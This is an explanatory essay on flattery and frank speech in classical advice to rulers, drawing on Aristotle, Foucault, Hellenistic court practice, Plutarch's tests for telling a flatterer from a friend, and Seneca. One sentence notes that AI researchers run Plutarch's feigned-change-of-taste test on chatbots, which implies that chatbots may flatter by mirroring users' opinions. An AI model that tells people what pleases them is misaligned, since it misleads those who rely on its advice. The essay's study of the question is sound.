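# The flatterer and the frank friend in advice to rulers

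## What were flattery and frank speech, and how did they become a problem of courts?

Flattery and frank speech are opposite ways of talking to someone who holds power. A flatterer pretends to be a friend and says or does what pleases another person for his own gain. A frank speaker tells someone an unwelcome truth for that person's good or the public's, usually at some risk to himself. Both are forms of counsel, one corrupt and one honest. Counsel is advice to someone who keeps the power to decide, so a counsellor cannot overrule his king, who can ignore him, dismiss him or have him killed.

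Most of the vocabulary comes from Greek writers of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, who called the flatterer *kolax* and frank speech *parrhesia*. They used both words for private life and for politics in democratic cities before anyone used them in a theory of royal courts. When the biographer and moralist Plutarch wrote his essay on telling a flatterer from a friend, in about AD 100, he took almost all his examples of frankness from kings and their courtiers. This change was mostly due to the monarchies that grew out of Alexander the Great's conquests.

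### The flatterer, the pleaser and the parasite

Aristotle defines the flatterer by his motive in a chapter of *The Nicomachean Ethics* on how people behave in company. Some people, he says, praise everything and never object because they think it a duty to give no pain, while others object to everything and do not care whom they hurt. Between them is a person for whom Greek had no name, who puts up with the right things, objects to the right things, and will cause slight pain now for the sake of great pleasure later. Aristotle calls people who always make themselves pleasant obsequious if they have no further aim, and flatterers if they do it for money or for what money buys.

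On this definition the two can say the same words to a king about a bad plan and leave him equally misinformed. They differ only in motive, which the king cannot see. Konstan (1997), in *Friendship in the Classical World*, notes that Aristotle took no interest in the practical problem of telling a pretender from a real friend. Aristotle did explain that pretenders succeed because most people want honour and would rather be loved than love. They therefore welcome a flatterer, who is an inferior friend or pretends to be one, and who pretends to love more than he is loved.

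The parasite, a comic type related to the flatterer, was a stock figure of Greek New Comedy in the fourth and third centuries BC. He hung about rich men's tables for the food, and audiences recognised him at once by his special mask. Plutarch considers this type harmless, since anyone can recognise a man who cares only for his belly. He warns instead against the man who doesn't seem to flatter and denies that he does.

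Not every ancient writer kept the two apart. In Athenaeus's *The Deipnosophists*, a long imaginary dinner conversation full of quotations from older books, one diner says there is no great difference between them. His main example is Cleisophus, a hanger-on of Philip II of Macedon, Alexander's father. When Philip lost an eye, Cleisophus appeared with a bandage over the same eye; when Philip hurt his leg, Cleisophus limped; when Philip ate something sour, Cleisophus made the same face. The courtiers of Dionysius the Younger, the weak-sighted ruler of Syracuse, groped for their dishes at supper until he guided their hands. These stories are second or third hand, often from hostile historians, and they prove little about what happened at any particular table. They do show that Greeks saw flattery at court as imitation that went well beyond words.

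### Frank speech in five parts

Modern writers on *parrhesia* most often start from the account that the French philosopher Michel Foucault gave in *Discourse and Truth*, a series of six lectures at Berkeley (Foucault, 1983). Joseph Pearson edited the text from tape recordings, and Foucault never wrote or corrected it, so its exact wording should be treated with caution. The word comes from Greek roots meaning "to say everything". It had a bad sense, close to chattering, but in classical texts it usually meant telling the truth, and Foucault finds five elements in it.

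In frank speech, the speaker says what he thinks in the plainest words he can find and makes it obvious that the opinion is his own.

The frank speaker is both sincere and right, since he says what he knows to be true. Foucault reports finding no ancient Greek text in which such a speaker doubts that he has the truth. The Greeks took a man's good moral character as the guarantee that he had the truth, and his courage as the sign that he was sincere.

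Danger is the third element of *parrhesia*. A philosopher who tells a tyrant that tyranny is incompatible with justice uses *parrhesia*, since the tyrant may exile or kill him. The risk can also be smaller, such as losing a friendship or, for an orator, popularity. A grammar teacher who tells children the truth runs no risk and so does not use *parrhesia*.

The fourth is criticism. The speaker tells the listener that he is acting or thinking wrongly, or confesses his own fault to someone who can punish him for it. The danger has to come from the listener's hurt or anger at what he hears. A defendant who sincerely incriminates himself is also in danger, but that alone does not make his words *parrhesia*.

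The last feature of frank speech is duty. The speaker could keep silent but feels that he ought to speak. A confession under torture does not count, because it is forced.

Foucault therefore concludes that frank speech always goes from the weaker party to the stronger, so a Greek would not have used the word for a father who scolds his child. He also concludes that a king or tyrant generally cannot use frank speech, because he risks nothing by speaking, though he can listen to it. Foucault describes frank speech as a game for two, in which the good ruler accepts what an honest adviser tells him, however unpleasant, and the tyrant ignores or punishes it.

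The second element is the weak point for anyone who has to take advice. Courage is decent evidence that a man believes what he says, but no evidence that he is correct. A king whose brave and sincere advisers disagree still has to find out which of them is right. By Foucault's own account, the Greeks hardly raised that question.

### What classicists dispute

Several classicists think Foucault's model fits only some of the ancient evidence. Atack, in *Plato, Foucault and the conceptualisation of parrhēsia*, collects cases that don't fit. Aristotle lists frank speech among the habits of the "great-souled" man, who speaks openly because he looks down on others. Aristotle also calls it the proper way for friends and brothers to talk to each other, and in Xenophon's historical romance about the Persian king Cyrus, two defeated noblemen have many frank conversations as equals. Atack notes that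 Foucault admitted after a lecture at Grenoble in 1982 that one of these texts gave him difficulty, but did not treat it as a problem in his later lectures.

Socrates is a harder case. Foucault treats him as the link between frank speech in politics and in private moral guidance, but in most of Plato's dialogues Socrates is not the weaker party. He asks the questions and decides what counts as an answer, and the other man risks humiliation. He plainly faces people who can kill him only at his trial, and even there he cross-examines his accuser. Foucault's chronology is also open to question. When a member of his Berkeley audience challenged it, he conceded that the political and philosophical kinds of frank speech may have existed side by side.

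Another dispute is over whether *parrhesia* can be rhetorical. Foucault treats it as the absence of rhetorical art. But the orator Demosthenes tells the Athenian assembly that he is speaking with *parrhesia*, and Atack thinks it perverse to deny that this announcement is itself a rhetorical device. The dispute matters for rulers because, if a man can put on plain speaking for effect, a flatterer can do so too.

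Konstan (2012), in *The Two Faces of Parrhêsia*, describes Athenian frank speech as an expectation that one could voice an unpopular opinion without fear of repression. He objects to calling it a right in the modern sense, and says it could become shamelessness.

Most of these criticisms of Foucault matter less for advice to rulers. Atack objects that he read a later figure, the philosopher before the tyrant, back into democratic Athens. At a court the adviser really is the weaker party and does run a risk, so Foucault's model works best in the setting it came from. It is still safer to treat inferiority and danger as the usual circumstances of frank speech, not as part of its definition.

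### From the assembly to the palace

In democratic Athens, *parrhesia*, or frank speech, belonged to citizens. Any citizen could address the assembly unless he had committed certain crimes. In Euripides' *Phoenician Women*, the exiled Polyneices says that losing *parrhesia* is the worst thing about exile, and his mother answers that not saying what one thinks is the lot of a slave. In politics, Athenians thought of flattery as something speakers did to the people. Isocrates, an Athenian teacher of rhetoric, told his fellow citizens that they hated flatterers in private life but rewarded them in public, and that they treated their critics like enemies of the city. But nobody claimed to be the assembly's friend. As Konstan explains, Athenians thought of friendship as a bond between equals and took candour between friends for granted, so the question of the true and the false friend did not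 arise in their public life.

The problem appears clearly in a letter under Isocrates' name, which dates from 340 or 339 BC if it is genuine. Isocrates recommends his pupil Diodotus to Antipater, who was governing Macedonia while King Philip was away. He describes Diodotus as moderate, thrifty, good company and above all frank, in the tactful way that shows good will towards friends. Certain princes in Asia had preferred flatterers to him. Isocrates argues that weak rulers like these resent frankness because they feel it forces them to do what they have not chosen. He says that the people who dare to disagree about what is advantageous actually give a ruler the most power to do what he wants, because they protect him from ruin, and monarchies face more dangers than cities. Most later defences of the frank adviser restate this argument in some form. It appeals to the ruler's own interest and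 requires no particular virtue of him except the patience to listen.

After Alexander's death in 323 BC, his generals divided his empire and made themselves kings. The men who served at their courts held the title *philoi tou basileōs*, "friends of the king". According to Chausserie-Laprée's *Le roi en son chœur* (2021), the earliest inscription to mention them is a letter that King Lysimachus sent to the city of Priene in about 286 BC. Strootman's study of the Hellenistic courts, which has a chapter on *Court Society*, describes them advising the king, running his finances, collecting taxes in the provinces, commanding his armies and fleets, and representing him in cities and at foreign courts. Most came from elite families. They drew no regular salary, but the king rewarded them with land and a share of the plunder. Guest-friendship, a personal tie strengthened by ritual and later by a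 hierarchy of court titles, bound them to his household.

Frank speech also moved from the public square to the king's court, where, Foucault adds, the people became a silent third party on whose behalf the advisers claimed to speak. The move was gradual. Isocrates' letter uses *parrhesia* in its courtly sense while Athens was still a democracy, and Chausserie-Laprée denies that it was ever peculiar to democracies. He argues that the Greeks saw it as foreign only to tyrannies. Kings openly asked for frank speech. At a council on the edge of India, Alexander repeatedly invited anyone who disagreed with him to say so. When a governor named Molon rebelled in the late 220s BC, the Seleucid king Antiochus III asked each of his councillors in turn for advice on how to respond.

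Chausserie-Laprée argues that these councils really deliberated, and that it was not rare for a ruler, even Alexander, to have to give way to the majority. In 316 BC Antigonus, one of the generals who fought over Alexander's empire, referred the fate of his rival Eumenes to his council and had to accept the majority's view. The councillors' influence rested on custom and on the king's need for his friends. They took no formal vote, nobody outside the council enforced its procedure, and the king ran it as he liked. If he stopped consulting them, they could leave. In 321 BC the regent Perdiccas stopped consulting his friends, and they went over to his rival Ptolemy, who had a reputation for treating people well.

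### Why the title "friend" made trouble

Aristotle had doubted that friendship with a king was possible. He says that people do not remain friends when one far surpasses the other in virtue, wealth or anything else, and that people far beneath a king do not expect to be his friends. The courts nonetheless used "friend" as the title of an office. Every senior adviser held it, and the devoted and the profiteers alike had reason to behave as friends do, by being pleasant, sharing the king's tastes and praising him. The king could not tell from the title which kind of man he was dealing with. Candour gave him some evidence, because the speaker had something to lose by it, and Konstan accordingly describes judicious frankness as the new test of a true friend. This also gave flatterers more reason to fake frankness, which is one of Plutarch's chief worries.

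Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, held that a young king's choice of friends decides whether he meets disaster or secures his throne. He remarked that one decision Philip V of Macedon announced at seventeen was probably not the boy's own, and that readers should suspect it came from the men around him.

According to Strootman, kings also wanted conflicting qualities in the courtiers they chose. They wanted men who depended on them, because men with no independent claim to rank were easy to remove and therefore loyal. They also wanted men stalwart enough to command an army on their own and to give frank advice. But a courtier who owed everything to the king's favour had the most to lose by annoying him. The physician Galen, in the second century AD, went further and wrote that the rich and powerful cannot expect honest counsel at all. His test of an honest critic was whether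 the man kept away from their houses, which ruled out courtiers.

Plutarch assumed that a king and a subordinate can have a disinterested friendship, just as equals can. Charles de Saint-Évremond, a French essayist writing in 1689, thought this was an illusion, and a dangerous one for the king's favourite. In his account, the king is tired of flatterers and wishes for a sincere friend. But when the favourite takes him at his word and treats him as a friend, the king acts as his master and punishes his familiarity as a servant's insolence.

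Nearly all the ancient evidence about flatterers must be read with caution, because "flatterer" was a term of abuse and the people who used it had often lost out. Philip II and Alexander weakened the old Macedonian nobility by promoting outsiders and lesser nobles. The historian Theopompus wrote that debauched and servile men had flocked to Macedonia from everywhere to become Philip's Companions, the title that preceded "friends". Polybius retorted that these same men had turned a petty kingdom into the greatest of monarchies. Athenaeus dwells on a "flatterer" called Agathocles, supposedly a Thessalian serf's son, whom Philip put in command of an army. Strootman observes that "son of a Thessalian serf" was a stock slur against anyone who had risen above his station. Some of the men in these stories surely did flatter, but others may have been capable newcomers described by historians who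 favoured their rivals.

### Books that say what friends dare not

If friends at court will not speak, a book might. Plutarch preserves a remark by Demetrius of Phalerum, an Athenian statesman who advised Ptolemy I of Egypt: the king should read books on kingship, because they contain what his friends are not bold enough to tell him. Modern scholars call such a work a mirror for princes, meaning a book of advice on how to rule, which its author addresses to a ruler or an heir. Isocrates wrote an early example for Nicocles, a young prince of Cyprus, and told him to choose the friends with whom he would govern best over those with whom he would pass the time most pleasantly. A book cannot lose its nerve in the king's presence. Its author can, however, and Strootman remarks drily that in the Hellenistic age kings normally ordered these books themselves. The genre lasted some two thousand years,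 and writers in other forms, from essays to dialogues, took up its questions. A few dates help to place the main names:

- Fourth century BC: Isocrates, Xenophon and Aristotle
- Third century BC: Han Fei, in China
- About AD 100: Plutarch, and Dio Chrysostom's orations on kingship
- Early eighth century: Wu Jing's record of the Chinese emperor Taizong's talks with his ministers
- 1159: John of Salisbury, *Policraticus*
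- About 1513: Niccolò Machiavelli, *The Prince*
- 1516: Erasmus, *The Education of a Christian Prince*, and Thomas More, *Utopia*
- 1528: Baldassare Castiglione, *The Book of the Courtier*

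## How does Plutarch tell a flatterer from a friend?

Plutarch's *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (1927, in Frank Cole Babbitt's translation), whose older English title is *How One May Discern A Flatterer From A Friend*, offers advice to Gaius Julius Antiochus Philopappus, a prince without a kingdom. His grandfather was the last king of Commagene, a small state on the upper Euphrates, until the emperor Vespasian deposed him in AD 72. Philopappus lived in Athens, where he held high office, and became a consul at Rome in 109. Sunčič (2007), in *Svoboda govora in prilizovanje v Plutarhovem Kako razlikovati prilizovalca od prijatelja*, notes that he once sponsored the choruses of all the Athenian tribes and then gave a feast for the winners. A rich patron of the arts with a royal name was likely to attract flatterers, and Babbitt suspects that Philopappus needed the warning.

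Plutarch's essay begins with the person being flattered. Most people forgive a man for loving himself, but Plutarch follows Plato in saying that self-love (*philautia* in Greek) makes him a bad judge of himself, because love is blind to the faults of what it loves. Each of us is therefore his own first and greatest flatterer. We want to have every good quality, come to believe that we do, and gladly let in an outsider who agrees. The flatterer rarely has to plant a false belief, since he can usually confirm one we already hold.

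### Why neither pleasantness nor criticism settles the matter

Plutarch argues against suspecting everyone who is agreeable, because friendship is itself one of the most pleasant things in life. Praise is not a reliable sign of flattery either, since a friend readily praises good actions. This praise makes the listener more willing to listen to his criticism, believing that he blames only when he must. Helpfulness doesn't distinguish the two either, because flatterers are often more helpful than friends.

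Criticism does not prove that an adviser is a friend, because a skilled flatterer imitates a friend's criticism, much as a cook adds something bitter to a dish that would otherwise be too sweet. His frankness, in Plutarch's phrase, "winks while it frowns". A ruler who keeps only the advisers who criticise him may therefore still be keeping flatterers.

A ruler can also mistake a friend for a flatterer. Plutarch compares the problem to sifting wheat mixed with wild seeds of the same size and shape. A fine sieve keeps the seeds in with the wheat, and a coarse one lets both fall through. In the same way, a ruler who sorts his friends too crudely will throw out good men with the bad. When the Persian nobleman Gobryas was wrestling an enemy in a dark room, he told Darius to strike even if the sword went through them both. Plutarch doesn't accept sacrificing a friend to get rid of a flatterer.

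Flatterers leave when a man loses his money or power, so misfortune is an almost infallible test, but it comes too late. Plutarch compares someone who waits for it to a person who learns about poisons by tasting them. He says one should test a friend before needing him, as one checks a coin before needing to spend it. Most of the essay explains how to do this while times are still good.

### Does he have tastes and opinions of his own?

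Friendship usually starts from shared tastes, so the flatterer begins by imitating his victim's. But his tastes have to change with each victim, and this gives him away. Plutarch advises watching whether a man always likes and praises the same things and lives by a single pattern. With a huntsman, the flatterer is mad about hunting. With a student, he grows a long beard and talks endlessly about right-angled triangles, then shaves it off when he meets a rich drinker. When Plato arrived at Syracuse and Dionysius took up philosophy, so many courtiers drew geometrical diagrams that they filled the palace with dust. Once Plato fell out of favour and Dionysius went back to wine and women, they forgot geometry as quickly as they had learned it. Plato, by contrast, was the same man at Syracuse as in his own school at Athens.

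A ruler can test a suspected flatterer by pretending that his own tastes have changed, and AI researchers now run much the same test on chatbots. Plutarch suggests criticizing a friend in front of the suspect, who will reply that he took a dislike to the man long ago. If the ruler later praises the same friend, the flatterer will be delighted and thank him on the man's behalf. If the ruler says he is retiring from public life, the flatterer will agree that they should both have escaped the turmoil years ago, then call a life of ease inglorious when the ruler says he is going back. Plutarch says that he has no use for a friend who nods whenever he does, since his shadow does it better.

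Plutarch also looks at what the person copies. A friend joins in what is good and picks up faults only by accident, as Plato's companions picked up his stoop. The flatterer copies faults on purpose, because sharing a man's vices looks like proof of exceptional devotion. Plutarch knew a man who divorced his wife after his friend had done the same, and who was then caught visiting her in secret. The flatterer also says that he falls short of your strengths and that his faults are worse than yours. If you ride well, he says he is a fair horseman but you are a centaur. If you are bad-tempered, he says his own temper is far worse.

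### What is he praising, and why?

Plutarch next considers the purpose of the pleasant behaviour. A perfume and a medicine may both smell sweet, but the perfume is made only for its smell, while the medicine is made to cure. Likewise, the flatterer will do anything to be agreeable, while the friend does what he ought to do, whether or not it is agreeable. The philosopher Menedemus, for example, reformed his friend Asclepiades's dissolute son by shutting his door on the young man and refusing to speak to him. You can't tell the purpose of a kind word from that word alone, so the test has to cover the whole relationship. If someone has never hurt or thwarted you, the relationship deserves suspicion. The Spartan king Agesilaus liked praise only from people who were also willing to blame him.

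Plutarch next considers whether a man is praising what you did or praising you. Praise is for the action if the speaker praises you more in your absence than to your face, wants to behave the same way himself, and praises anyone else who does likewise. He also doesn't say one thing today and the opposite tomorrow. But the chief sign is whether you yourself regret the action or feel ashamed of it. If your conscience rejects the praise, the flatterer can't sway you.

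Plutarch thinks the worst thing a flatterer can do is call a vice by the name of a virtue. The flatterer calls extravagance generosity, cowardice self-preservation, and an overbearing man spirited. Plutarch borrows the idea from Thucydides, who described how the Greeks came to call reckless daring courage during their civil wars. Most of Plutarch's own examples are rulers. Flatterers told the people of Sicily that the savagery of the tyrants Dionysius and Phalaris was hatred of wickedness. In Egypt they called Ptolemy's religious frenzies piety, and at Rome they passed off Mark Antony's excesses as the good humour of a lucky man.

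Calling a ruler's vices virtues does more harm than ordinary praise. Applauding a bad speech does brief harm in one matter, and an ugly man who is told he is handsome doesn't believe it for long and is not much hurt by it. But a ruler who has learned to think of his cruelty as justice no longer feels ashamed of it, and so has no reason to stop. Plutarch compares the flatterers who do this to servants who steal from the seed-corn instead of from the heap of grain, because later actions grow from character. The renaming also makes it harder for the ruler to accept honest advice, since a friend who tells him that a punishment is cruel now seems to him to be objecting to one of his virtues.

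Intelligent people are on their guard against praise, so a skilled flatterer approaches them indirectly. He may report compliments from strangers in the market-place, or rush in to ask about a discreditable rumour that he has made up himself. When his victim denies it, he says he never believed it of so generous a man. If the victim prides himself on being above compliments, the flatterer asks for his advice or gives him something to correct. King Mithridates fancied himself as a doctor, and his companions let him cut and cauterise them. They did not praise him, but he took their trust as proof of his skill.

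To expose a flatterer who disguises praise as a request for help, Plutarch recommends giving deliberately absurd advice or making senseless corrections to the man's work. Someone who really wanted help will object, but a flatterer will exclaim that every suggestion is excellent, because he wanted only to make you feel wise.

People can flatter by giving way as well as by speaking. Plutarch describes men who take the front seats at the theatre in order to give them up to the rich, and speakers who start an argument in a meeting and drop it as soon as a powerful man takes the other side. Deferring to experience, virtue or age is reasonable, but these men show that they are flatterers by deferring to wealth and reputation. The painter Apelles did the opposite when Megabyzus, a grand visitor, began to lecture him about line and shading. Apelles told him that the boys grinding the colours had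 admired his purple robe while he kept quiet, but were now laughing at him. Plutarch also quotes the philosopher Carneades, who said that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding, because their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners fall on purpose, while a horse doesn't know who is riding it.

### False frankness

Plutarch introduces the flatterer who criticises by comparing him to a sham Heracles in one of Menander's comedies, who comes on stage with a hollow club. This flatterer wants a reputation for hating wrongdoing, so he makes a show of being harsh, mostly to people other than his victim. He bullies his servants, pounces on his relatives' mistakes and refuses to admire anyone outside. He is equally fierce with his victim about an unfashionable haircut, a badly placed piece of furniture or a neglected dog, but goes quiet when the same man insults his wife,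 neglects his children or squanders his money. The courtiers of one of the Ptolemies, a king who posed as a scholar, would argue with him until midnight over an obscure word or a line of verse, but none of them opposed him when he turned to cruelty and violence. Plutarch likens them to someone who uses a surgeon's lancet to trim the hair and nails of a patient covered in tumours.

Other flatterers criticise in order to please. When the emperor Tiberius came into the Senate, a senator stood up and declared that free men ought to speak openly. Once everyone had fallen silent and Tiberius was listening, the senator accused him of working too hard for their sake, day and night, with no care for his health. According to Plutarch, the orator Cassius Severus remarked that such frankness would be the death of the man. The accusation looks like brave speech because it has a solemn opening and a charge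 that supposedly nobody else dares to make. One can recognise it as flattery by asking whether Tiberius would have minded hearing that the charge was true.

Plutarch regards such speeches as fairly harmless. He is much more concerned about the flatterer who accuses a man of the opposite of his real fault. Flatterers tell a miser that he is a reckless spendthrift who will starve with his children, and they tell rulers who are savage to their subjects to stop being so merciful. The false criticism pleases its target and also makes his fault worse, because a harsh man who tries to correct his supposed leniency will become harsher. Antony's friends did this to him over Cleopatra. They scolded him for being cold and haughty to a woman who had left a great kingdom to follow him on his marches. He enjoyed their reproaches more than any praise, and did not notice that they were drawing him towards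 her. Plutarch compares this to mixing wine with hemlock. Wine by itself was supposed to be an antidote, but mixed with the poison it carried the poison to the heart faster.

### Passions, services and other friends

For his next test, Plutarch divides the soul into a part that reasons and loves truth and an emotional part that loves falsehood. He says that a friend advises the first and a flatterer encourages the second. The flatterer says "punish" to an angry man and "run" to a frightened one. A man in a rage is in no state to notice this, so Plutarch recommends watching small matters, where the head is clearer and the flatterer behaves in the same way. For example, someone who has eaten and drunk too much may wonder whether to skip the baths and go easy on his food. A friend tells him to be careful, while a flatterer drags him off to the baths and has him order some new dish.

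Plutarch says friends and flatterers differ in how they do favours. When asked for help, a friend says he will do it if he can and if it can be done, while a flatterer says "just tell me what you want". A friend joins a project after he has looked into it and agreed that it is sound. A flatterer sits through the discussion frowning to look wise, waits for the great man's opinion, and then says he was about to make the same point. Friends also help quietly. When the philosopher Arcesilaus visited a poor man who was ill, he rearranged the pillow and slipped some money under it. A flatterer runs about, sweats, and describes all the enemies he has made on the other man's behalf.

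Plutarch gives more weight to the kind of service a man will perform than to his manner. A friend volunteers for anything that involves expense, danger or hard work but begs to be left out of anything disgraceful, while a flatterer makes excuses to avoid danger and will do something disgraceful at once. The Athenian statesman Phocion once told the Macedonian Antipater that he could not be both his friend and his flatterer. Plutarch explains in *Life of Phocion, 30* that Antipater had asked Phocion for something improper, but he doesn't say what.

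Plutarch does not keep to his own rule that a friend should refuse shameful services. One of his examples of quiet help is Lacydes, whose friend Cephisocrates was on trial. When the prosecutor demanded a ring that was the main evidence, Cephisocrates let it drop, and Lacydes kept his foot on it until the jury had acquitted his friend. Plutarch admires Lacydes's modesty in telling nobody. Yet hiding evidence from a court looks very like a shameful service, and Plutarch himself says in the next chapter that friends do not help each other in wrongdoing. Since he could overlook this conflict in a story he liked, a ruler who badly wants a favour may easily do the same.

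Plutarch's last test is how a man treats your other friends. A true friend wants you to have many. A flatterer doesn't, because he looks like a fake next to a real friend. Plutarch tells of a painter who had painted some cocks badly and ordered his servant to keep live ones away from the picture. The flatterer likewise tries to drive better men away, and if he can't, he grovels to them in public and slanders them in private. Medius, the chief of Alexander's flatterers, advised his colleagues to slander boldly, because even if the victim healed the wound, the scar would remain. By Plutarch's account, such slanders led Alexander to destroy Callisthenes, Parmenio and Philotas, and left him in the hands of men who dressed him up as a god.

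Speaking ill of rivals in secret is probably the flatterer's most damaging habit at court, since it removes the people who could have exposed his other habits. It is also hard to judge fairly, because an honest adviser who warns the king that a colleague is a flatterer is speaking ill of a rival too, just as Medius did. Plutarch separates the two mainly by the flatterer's secrecy, but a king usually hears such warnings in private whoever brings them. The story of Alexander also needs some caution. Sunčič points out that Plutarch ignores these flatterers in his essay on Alexander's fortune and only touches on them in his biography, probably to avoid tarnishing his hero. Plutarch seems to have blamed them when he needed an example of what flattery does.

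### A minister praises a harsh decree

To see how the tests work together, suppose a king orders his soldiers to burn any village that has hidden a deserter, and his chief minister calls the order a magnificent act of firmness.

The king can first ask whether the minister is praising the decree or him. Suppose the minister says that only a ruler of such strength could have signed it, but a year ago he called a neighbouring king a butcher for doing the same thing. His praise then depends on who acts rather than on what he does. The word "firmness" should also bother the king, because the decree orders the burning of houses whose owners have hidden nobody.

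Next the king asks the minister for criticism. The minister objects to a clumsy phrase in the opening sentence and says the royal seal should be larger. He doesn't mention the villagers, and is frank only about parts of the decree where frankness cannot hurt.

When pressed to say whether the king is at fault, the minister takes a deep breath and replies that His Majesty has always been too soft-hearted. Judging by the decree, the king's real fault is the opposite, and the reply invites him to be even harsher.

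A week later the king says he has been sleeping badly and now thinks the decree cruel. The minister confesses that he had doubts from the start.

Together these answers are strong evidence, especially the last. But another minister might sincerely believe that burning a few villages will end desertion and save the kingdom. He passes the tests of praise and reversal, because he praised the neighbouring king too and argues against his own king when the king wavers. He also thinks the king is too merciful and says so, which makes him look like a flatterer on the third test, although he is honest and has terrible judgement. A third minister might hate the decree but give the same answers as the flatterer because he is afraid. He wants no reward, so he is not a flatterer by Aristotle's definition. Plutarch's tests can show a king that a man's advice follows the king's wishes, but they are much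 worse at showing why, and they do not show whether the advice is right.

### Which tests would a clever flatterer pass?

A flatterer who has read Plutarch's essay can pass several of its tests. The king's feigned change of mind and his absurd suggestion work only if the flatterer doesn't expect them. Once he suspects a trap, he can argue with the king for half an hour before giving in, or reject an obviously silly idea and earn a reputation for independence without risk. Plutarch gives no example of a ruler who tried either trap. If a king often lies about his opinions, his honest advisers will stop taking them seriously. And an adviser may change his mind along with the king for a good reason, such as new information that reached them both.

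A flatterer can easily seem constant if he has only one patron and that patron's tastes never change. Judging people by their constancy can also make an innocent man look like a flatterer. Plutarch calls Alcibiades the greatest of flatterers because he joked and kept racehorses at Athens, took cold baths at Sparta and drank hard in Thrace. But an envoy who has to live among foreigners might do much the same without deceiving anyone about anything important.

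Other tests are harder for a flatterer to pass because passing them means giving up or risking what he came for. If he refuses a shameful favour that the ruler wants, he risks losing the ruler's goodwill. Attacking a serious fault carries the same risk, and welcoming better men to court means sharing his place with them. Plutarch never states the general principle that criticism is evidence of friendship when it touches something that hurts, but his image of the lancet that trims only hair and nails depends on it. A patient flatterer could still accept a small loss of favour now to gain greater trust later, so the evidence is strongest when the matter is important and the behaviour is repeated.

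Many of Plutarch's tests are hard for a ruler to use because they require self-knowledge, which flattery has weakened. A king can notice that a man criticises only trifles, or charges him with the opposite of his real fault, only if he knows what his faults are and which are serious. Plutarch states this condition openly in the test of passion, where he says that we shall recognise the flatterer if we are aware of our own greed, shamelessness and cowardice. The chief test of praise is the listener's own conscience, but it fails in the case Plutarch considers worst. A king who has learned to call his cruelty "hatred of wickedness" feels no shame when someone praises him for it, so the praise seems sound.

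Some of the tests avoid this problem because they require no special insight into the ruler's own character. He can find out how a man talks to servants, whom he gives way to and what he said about a neighbouring king. He can also make an absurd suggestion and see whether the man agrees, but only on a subject he himself understands. Mithridates, an amateur doctor, might not have known which of his own treatments were absurd.

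Plutarch's answer is "Know thyself", the maxim of Apollo's temple at Delphi, and he had already called the flatterer an enemy of Apollo. After the last of the tests, he urges his readers to root out self-love and conceit. They should examine how far their nature, upbringing and education fall short, and how many faults of word, deed and feeling are mixed in with them. A man who does this honestly will realise that he needs a friend to blame him when he behaves badly and has little need of one who praises him.

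This is a better reply to the circularity than it first seems. The ruler only has to accept that he has serious faults of some kind to become suspicious of an adviser who has never mentioned one. He doesn't need to know which faults his flatterers have hidden, because the critics he keeps can tell him. In his Berkeley lectures, Foucault put self-love at the centre of the essay and treated frank speech as the defence against it. Sunčič objects that Foucault left out flattery altogether, which is the subject of most of the text. The two readings are compatible if a ruler can start with a little self-doubt and gradually gain both self-knowledge and good friends, with each helping him gain more of the other.

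A little self-knowledge may not be enough to protect a ruler from flatterers. Plutarch's model of self-knowledge is Alexander, who said he did not believe the people who called him a god, since he still needed sleep and desired women. But one chapter earlier, Plutarch says that Alexander killed his honest friends and gave himself up to men who worshipped him.

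## Why do the powerful hear flattery even when they want the truth?

A ruler who wants honest advice has to get it from people whose careers depend on him. Ancient writers mostly blamed flattery on the ruler's vanity and the courtier's greed. Since the 1990s economists have built models in which flattery arises without either vice. In them, a sensible boss rewards good work as best he can, and decent subordinates still learn to repeat his opinions to him.

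### Vain rulers and frightened ones

Plutarch starts from self-love, which makes each of us his own first flatterer. Everyone has self-love, but the powerful also attract a crowd of flatterers, because there is more to gain from flattering them. Plutarch observes that flattery attaches itself to great houses rather than to the poor or obscure, and that it often overturns kingdoms. He adds that decent men are especially exposed, comparing them to the soft, sweet wood in which woodworms breed most. Presumably he means that a generous man thinks well of other people and believes their affection is sincere.

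Plutarch also notices that a courtier who is visibly pained by the king's vices comes under suspicion. Such suspicion harmed or ruined Dion under Dionysius of Syracuse, Samius under Philip and Cleomenes under Ptolemy. A court can therefore fill with flatterers even if no one in it changes his ways, because the men who object lose their places.

Aristotle is more interested in what kind of ruler wants flatterers. *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory*, a study of the Greek *kolax* (flatterer) and his modern descendants, gathers the relevant passages of the *Politics*. Aristotle calls tyranny the corrupt form of kingship, because a king rules for the common good and a tyrant for himself. A king's friends keep him safe, but a tyrant distrusts his friends and honours people who fawn on him. Aristotle sees the same thing in extreme democracies, where the people honour demagogues. Plato's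 tyrant is even worse off, because he needs the worst people and has to flatter them himself.

Aristotle's account fits a ruler who prefers flattery, but applies less to one who wants the truth. Distrust may connect the two cases, because a frank friend shows that he thinks for himself, and a ruler who fears plots may find that alarming even while he values the advice.

### What the great man lacks

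In *L. Annaeus Seneca on Benefits*, the Roman philosopher Seneca asks how anyone can repay a benefactor who already has everything. Some people secretly hope that their benefactor will get into trouble so that they can rescue him. Seneca thinks this is ungrateful and also unnecessary, because the most powerful people in the world lack someone to tell them the truth.

He explains the shortage by competition and habit. The great man's friends compete to deceive him as pleasantly as they can, and none of them says what he thinks. After enough of this, the great man can no longer recognise the truth, so wanting it does not help him much. He treats claims that nobody has investigated as certain. He thinks it as shameful to change his mind as to lose a battle, and he believes that institutions close to collapse will last for ever. Because he doesn't know his own strength, he starts useless wars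 and breaks a peace that was doing him good.

Seneca's main example is Xerxes, the Persian king who invaded Greece in 480 BC. One courtier told him the Greeks would run away when they heard he had declared war. Another worried that he would find only empty cities and have no use for his enormous army. A third said the seas were too narrow for his fleets and the sky hardly big enough for his soldiers' javelins. Only Demaratus, a Spartan at his court, warned him that an army too large to govern was a danger to its own commander, and that three hundred men would stop it in a mountain pass. After the defeat, Xerxes thanked Demaratus and let him name his reward. Demaratus asked to drive into the city of Sardis in a chariot, wearing his tiara upright as only kings could. Seneca sourly calls the nation wretched because the only man who told the king the truth did not tell it to himself.

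The speech is poor evidence of what Demaratus said. Seneca wrote some five centuries later, and the prophecy gives the number of defenders and the name of the pass, so whoever wrote it plainly knew the result. The order of events is still instructive, because Xerxes found out which of his advisers was honest only after he had lost the war.

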